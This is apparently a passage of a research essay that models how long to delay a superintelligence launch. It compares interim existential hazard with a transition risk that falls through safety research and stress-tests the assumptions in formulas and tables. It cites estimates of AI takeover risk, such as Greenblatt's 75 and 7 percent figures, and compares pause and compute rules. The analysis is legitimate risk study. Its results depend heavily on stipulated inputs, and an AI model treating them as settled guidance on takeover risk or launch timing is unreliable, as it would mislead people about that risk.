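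The AI Futures Project thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, and proposes that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. That five-year pause would last more than three times as long as cooperation does in Gan's main example. To sustain it, the two countries would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or firm control over the chips that accumulate while they wait.

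## Which assumptions change the recommended delay most?

In the base case with a 1 percent interim hazard, the best wait is about eight years, and people launch when the transition risk has fallen to 8.7 percent. This result assumes that a successful launch ends all existential risk, that research can push the transition risk arbitrarily close to zero, and that the planner knows the interim hazard exactly. All three assumptions are doubtful. When they are relaxed one at a time, the effect ranges from changing the best wait by a few months to making it best to wait forever.

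### If success leaves some danger behind

Suppose a successful launch lowers the yearly hazard from 1 percent to 0.5 percent instead of to zero. Any constant hazard above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually, so every launch date gives a zero chance of surviving forever. The planner needs another way to compare dates, and a simple one is civilisation's expected lifespan.

Call the post-transition hazard h. After a successful launch, civilisation lasts 1/h years on average, or 200 years at 0.5 percent. Bostrom's life-expectancy model also works for a civilisation, with d and h in place of the two death rates, and gives a launch threshold of

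q* = (d − h)/(d + r).

With h at 0.5 percent, the threshold is 0.005/0.115, or 4.3 percent, half its earlier level. The transition risk takes about 14.5 years to fall that far. Launching at that point gives civilisation an expected lifespan of 179 years, compared with 160 if people launch at once and 100 if they never launch. A planner who wrongly assumed that success ends all risk would launch after eight years and lose less than three of the 179 years.

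The recommended delay depends on what share of the interim hazard a successful transition removes. Each time that share halves, the threshold halves and the base-case wait grows by 6.6 years. If success removes only a tenth of the hazard, the best wait is about 30 years. If it removes none, the threshold is zero, which the transition risk never reaches. Launching would then risk immediate catastrophe without improving safety, so by this standard people should never launch.

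That conclusion depends on counting every year of civilisation equally. If each year after a successful launch were worth twice as much as a year before it, a launch that left the hazard at 1 percent would be worthwhile after 14.5 years.

The best delay also depends on whether the remaining hazard lasts. Suppose it fades after the launch, and all later risks total 30 percent whatever the launch date. The chance of surviving forever is then 30 percent lower at every date, and the best wait is eight years again.

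*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses the optimistic view that people could use aligned superintelligence to solve the remaining problems, as an objection to preparing for those problems now. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that the case for existential risk being only temporarily high is too weak unless it appeals to AI, which leaves superintelligence as the main reason to expect a large fall in risk. Even an aligned system might leave a lasting danger, as the invention of nuclear weapons did, particularly if several hostile states each controlled one.

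The recommended delay depends less on the risk that remains after a successful launch than either side of this dispute might suggest. If a yearly risk of 0.1 percent remained, or about 10 percent a century, the best wait would be nine years instead of eight. That much risk would rule out a very long future, which is Thorstad's concern, but it hardly affects when to launch. The delay changes a lot only if at least half of today's yearly risk remains.

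### If research cannot remove all the risk

Research might solve most alignment problems and still leave some that no amount of time would fix. Suppose the transition risk levels off at f instead of falling towards zero:

q(t) = f + (q0 − f) × exp(−rt).

Only the part above f still shrinks, so waiting lowers total risk while r × (q − f) > d × (1 − q). The threshold becomes

q* = (d + r × f)/(d + r).

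If f is 5 percent, the threshold is about 13 percent and the best wait is 5.7 years. The threshold rises because each year of waiting removes less risk than in the base case, while the interim hazard stays the same. Total risk after the best wait is 18 percent, two percentage points lower than with an immediate launch. That reduction is less than half the one in the base case. If f is above about 12.4 percent, launching at once minimizes total risk.

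Doubt about whether research works has the same effect as a floor on the transition risk. Suppose the risk is equally likely to fall by a tenth each year or to stay at 20 percent. The average risk then levels off at 10 percent, and the best fixed wait is 2.4 years, with an 80.3 percent chance of success. If a year of research showed whether the risk was falling, people could keep waiting if it was and launch immediately if it wasn't, which would raise the chance of success to 81.8 percent.

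Published judgements do not show whether the transition risk has a floor. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates a 75 percent risk of AI takeover if almost nobody works on preventing it, and 7 percent if strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work. Even on the generous assumption that the extra time explains the whole difference, a steady fall of 21 percent a year fits both figures, and so does a faster fall towards a floor of 6 percent. If the interim hazard is 1 percent a year, the best wait is about twelve years without the floor and about eight with it. An estimate for a wait between zero and ten years would help to distinguish the two curves if it assumed the same effort throughout.

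### If nobody knows the hazard

If the interim hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 percent a year, the average is still 1 percent, so the first year of waiting is as dangerous as before. But each year a civilisation survives makes the lower rate more likely. After 8.6 years, the probability of the lower rate has risen from 50 to 54 percent, and the expected hazard has fallen from 1 to 0.93 percent a year.

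The best wait is therefore 8.6 years, about seven months longer than if the hazard were known to be 1 percent. This holds even if nobody notices the evidence, because a planner who fixes the date today and averages the chances of survival in the two cases gets the same answer.

Knowing the true rate would be much more useful than adjusting for the uncertainty. A planner who knew it would wait 29 years at 0.1 percent and 2.6 years at 1.9 percent, and the average chance of success would be 88.5 percent instead of 84.6 percent.

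More extreme uncertainty about the hazard can greatly change the best wait. If there is a 90 percent chance that the hazard is zero and a 10 percent chance that it is 10 percent a year, the average is again 1 percent, but the best wait is about 119 years, because a civilisation that survives the first few decades almost certainly faces no hazard. Waiting 119 years instead of 30 raises the chance of success only from 89.7 to 90 percent.

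The table collects the results.

| Assumption changed | Transition risk at launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 8 years |
| Success leaves a hazard of 0.5% a year | 4.3% | 14.5 years |
| Success leaves the hazard at 1% a year | no launch | never |
| Transition risk levels off at 5% | 13.2% | 5.7 years |
| Even odds that research achieves nothing | 17.8% on average | 2.4 years |
| Hazard is 0.1% or 1.9%, with even odds | 8.1% | 8.6 years |
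| Hazard is probably zero but may be 10% | almost zero | 119 years |

### What a mistimed launch costs

The next table shows the chance of a successful launch in the base case and with one input changed. As in the waiting rule, success ends all later risk.

| True situation | Launch now | After 4 years | After 8 years | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, 1% hazard | 80.0% | 83.5% | 84.4% | 82.5% | 73.5% |
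| Hazard is 0.1% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 90.7% | 94.5% | 96.2% |
| Hazard is 3% | 80.0% | 77.1% | 71.9% | 61.1% | 40.3% |
| Transition risk levels off at 5% | 80.0% | 81.8% | 81.7% | 79.1% | 69.9% |
| Transition risk falls by only 2% a year | 80.0% | 78.4% | 76.6% | 73.4% | 66.0% |
| Transition risk today is 50% | 50.0% | 64.6% | 72.4% | 77.2% | 72.5% |

In the first row, launching eight years too early loses 4.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for launching eight years too late. But waiting 30 years is worse than launching immediately.

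A wrong belief about the inputs can cause a far larger loss than a wrong date within one row. Someone who launches at once, thinking today's transition risk is 5 percent, loses 27 points if it is really 50 percent. Waiting 30 years in the belief that the yearly hazard is 0.1 percent loses almost 40 points if it is really 3 percent. Of the five dates in the table, eight years has the smallest worst-case loss, at about eight points. That result depends on which situations the table includes, and leaving out the 3 percent hazard would favour a longer wait.

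Deciding whether to wait one year is much easier than choosing a launch date. A one-year wait loses about 0.4 points in the two rows where an immediate launch is best, and gains between 0.7 and 4.5 points in the others. People can also reconsider after a year's pause, but they can't undo a launch. The case for some delay is therefore stronger than the case for any particular date, as long as people can end the pause when they choose.

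### When does any delay raise total risk?

Under the waiting rule, launching immediately is best once the interim hazard exceeds r × q0/(1 − q0). This threshold depends heavily on q0, today's transition risk. With base-case progress, it is about 0.55 percent a year if the transition risk is 5 percent, 2.6 percent if it is 20 percent, 10.5 percent if it is 50 percent, and 32 percent if it is 75 percent.

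If research makes moderate progress, people who put today's transition risk at 50 percent or more can support some delay without settling how high the yearly risk of waiting is. For someone who puts the transition risk at 5 percent, the decision depends on that yearly risk, and they should launch at once if it is 1 percent.

At the other extreme, Bostrom notes that in his life-expectancy model, people should never launch superintelligence if the transition risk is high enough and research does too little to lower it.

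Slowing development can do harm if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's takeoff scenario, one rule cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of a lab's computing power and reserves 25 percent for safety. Under that assumption, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer with every dangerous system. Making researchers use older models raises it by 16.8 points.

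Gan also compares the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works, each with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed. The rule that reserves computing power lowers that risk in all ten cases, by 15 to 71 percentage points. A year's pause that moves capability researchers' chips to safety lowers it by 21 to 68 points. Two rules that slow development mostly at the end are less reliable. Depending on the assumption, a monthly ceiling on risk raises the probability of catastrophe by as much as 24 points or lowers it by as much as 74, and the older-model rule raises it by as much as 12 or lowers it by as much as 36.

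In the companion paper on computing power, Gan changes the assumptions behind the hazard one at a time. Doing more of the customer-funded safety work early, instead of at a constant rate, helps in every case, but the benefit ranges from 0.5 to 8.5 points.

### When one event changes several inputs

Stress tests that change one input at a time can miss the most important cases, because a single event may change several inputs. A serious conflict between great powers, for instance, could both raise the yearly risk while waiting and slow safety research.

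If conflict raises the hazard from 1 to 1.5 percent a year, the best wait falls from eight years to four and a half. If conflict instead slows research, so that the transition risk falls by 5 percent a year rather than 10, the best wait is four years. If it does both, the threshold rises to 22.6 percent, and the best choice under the waiting rule is to launch at once.

But conflict would probably also make an immediate launch more dangerous, since developers would hurry and governments would want the system for military use. If conflict raised today's transition risk from 20 to 30 percent, the best wait would be five and a half years. A planner who ignored this third effect would launch too early.

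The way a pause is carried out affects how long it should last, because a pause can change the model's inputs. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and perhaps less competent alignment research. A pause could also bring a recession, after which people might see the world as a struggle over limited resources and become more willing to fight. Both effects would raise d during the wait, and the shift to military work would also lower r.

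Political will can both lengthen a pause and speed up safety research. In Greenblatt's plans, the governments that secure the most time also support the most safety work. A long pause is then most likely where research is going well, so an estimate of r for the average world would be too low for the worlds that actually pause. In the racing model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, a more crowded industry spends less of its resources on safety, which could both raise today's transition risk and slow its decline.

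More capable AI might raise both the danger of misuse and the productivity of safety research. If it doubled d and r, the recommended wait would fall from eight years to four, because everything in the calculation would happen twice as fast. The threshold would still be 8.7 percent, and total risk at the best date would still be 15.6 percent.

The hazards before and after the launch may also share a cause. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that success with one challenge makes success with others more likely. For example, a society that used AI to improve its collective reasoning would make fewer mistakes elsewhere, so it might have both a safer launch and a lower post-transition hazard.

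Links between the yearly hazard and the pace of research matter most to planners who can respond to events. Suppose the world is equally likely to be calm, with a yearly hazard of 0.5 percent and research that cuts the transition risk by 15 percent a year, or tense, with a hazard of 1.5 percent and a cut of 5 percent a year. If the planner must fix one date in advance, the best wait is about seven years, whether or not low hazard and fast research go together. A planner who could tell which world they were in would wait almost twelve years in the calm one and launch at once in the tense one, raising the average chance of success from 83.9 to 85.8 percent.

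### Ranking the inputs

The next table varies one input at a time over a disputed range and keeps the others at their base-case values, with a 1 percent hazard. The lower figure for the interim hazard is the sum of the expert medians for extinction from nuclear war and from engineered pathogens in the 2022 forecasting tournament. The upper figure uses Samotsvety's forecast for a world war and makes the extreme assumption that every such war would destroy humanity's prospects. The range for the floor is illustrative.

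| Input | Range | Best delay | Total risk at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the hazard that success removes | all to none | 8 years to never | catastrophe is certain eventually unless success removes it all |
| Interim hazard | 0.02% to 1.3% a year | 44 years to 6 years | 1% to 17% |
| Transition risk today | 5% to 75% | none to 20 years | 5% to 26% |
| Yearly fall in transition risk | 2% to 47% | none, rising to 8 years, then 4 years | 20% to 5.5% |
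| Floor under the transition risk | 0% to 10% | 8 years to 2.4 years | 15.6% to 19.7% |
| Spread around a 1% average hazard | none, to 0.1% or 1.9% | 8 years to 8.6 years | 15.6% to 15.4% |

The hazards before and after launch most affect how long to wait. Whether to wait at all depends more on the transition risk and how fast research lowers it. Within these ranges, the hazard before launch never reaches the 2.6 percent a year at which an immediate launch would be best, but the transition risk and its yearly fall both reach values that make waiting harmful. The 1 percent hazard before launch in these stress tests is also high compared with published estimates of extinction risk. If that hazard were 0.1 percent a year, an immediate launch would be best only if today's transition risk were below 1 percent or fell by less than about 0.4 percent of its value each year.

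Ranking the assumptions by their effect on total risk gives a different order. Today's transition risk comes first, and the interim hazard and the speed of research are nearly tied for second. The speed of research looks less important in the ranking by delay because the recommended wait is short when research is either very slow or very fast. Gan's results suggest that measuring the speed of research would be especially valuable. A regulator who could rule out research less productive than the scenario assumes could keep both the risk ceiling and the twelve-month deadline by giving up 4.1 percent of five-year customer services, instead of the 13 percent needed when productivity might be as low as 0.69 times that level.

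Two kinds of evidence would narrow the range of estimates for that productivity, though no single experiment can measure it. Developers could apply last year's safety methods, unchanged, to each new model and record how many known failures they still prevent. This would show how well knowledge transfers between generations of models. Forecasters could also estimate each year the risk of a launch that year, keeping the same assumptions about policy. The yearly change in their estimates would be a direct, if subjective, estimate of r, and if the estimates stopped falling, that would be evidence of a floor on the risk.

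Estimates of today's transition risk would improve most if the question specified a launch date and a set of safeguards. The independent assessors that Lifland and colleagues propose would have to produce roughly this kind of estimate for each company.

Estimating the interim hazard requires forecasts of both how likely a catastrophe of a given size is and how likely its survivors are to recover, but surveys rarely cover the two together. Historical and laboratory evidence can help with the first forecast but is much less useful for the second. Researchers could study how the inputs are linked by asking the same forecasters how a war or a pause would change both the hazard and the progress of safety research.

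The post-transition hazard is the hardest to measure, because all the evidence will come after launch. Forecasters could still estimate the danger from each cause twice, first without superintelligence and then with an aligned one. Aligned superintelligence might nearly eliminate the danger from engineered diseases if defences improved quickly enough, but it might not do the same for war between states with rival superintelligences. Even a rough breakdown would show whether a successful transition is likely to remove most of the hazard or less than half of it.
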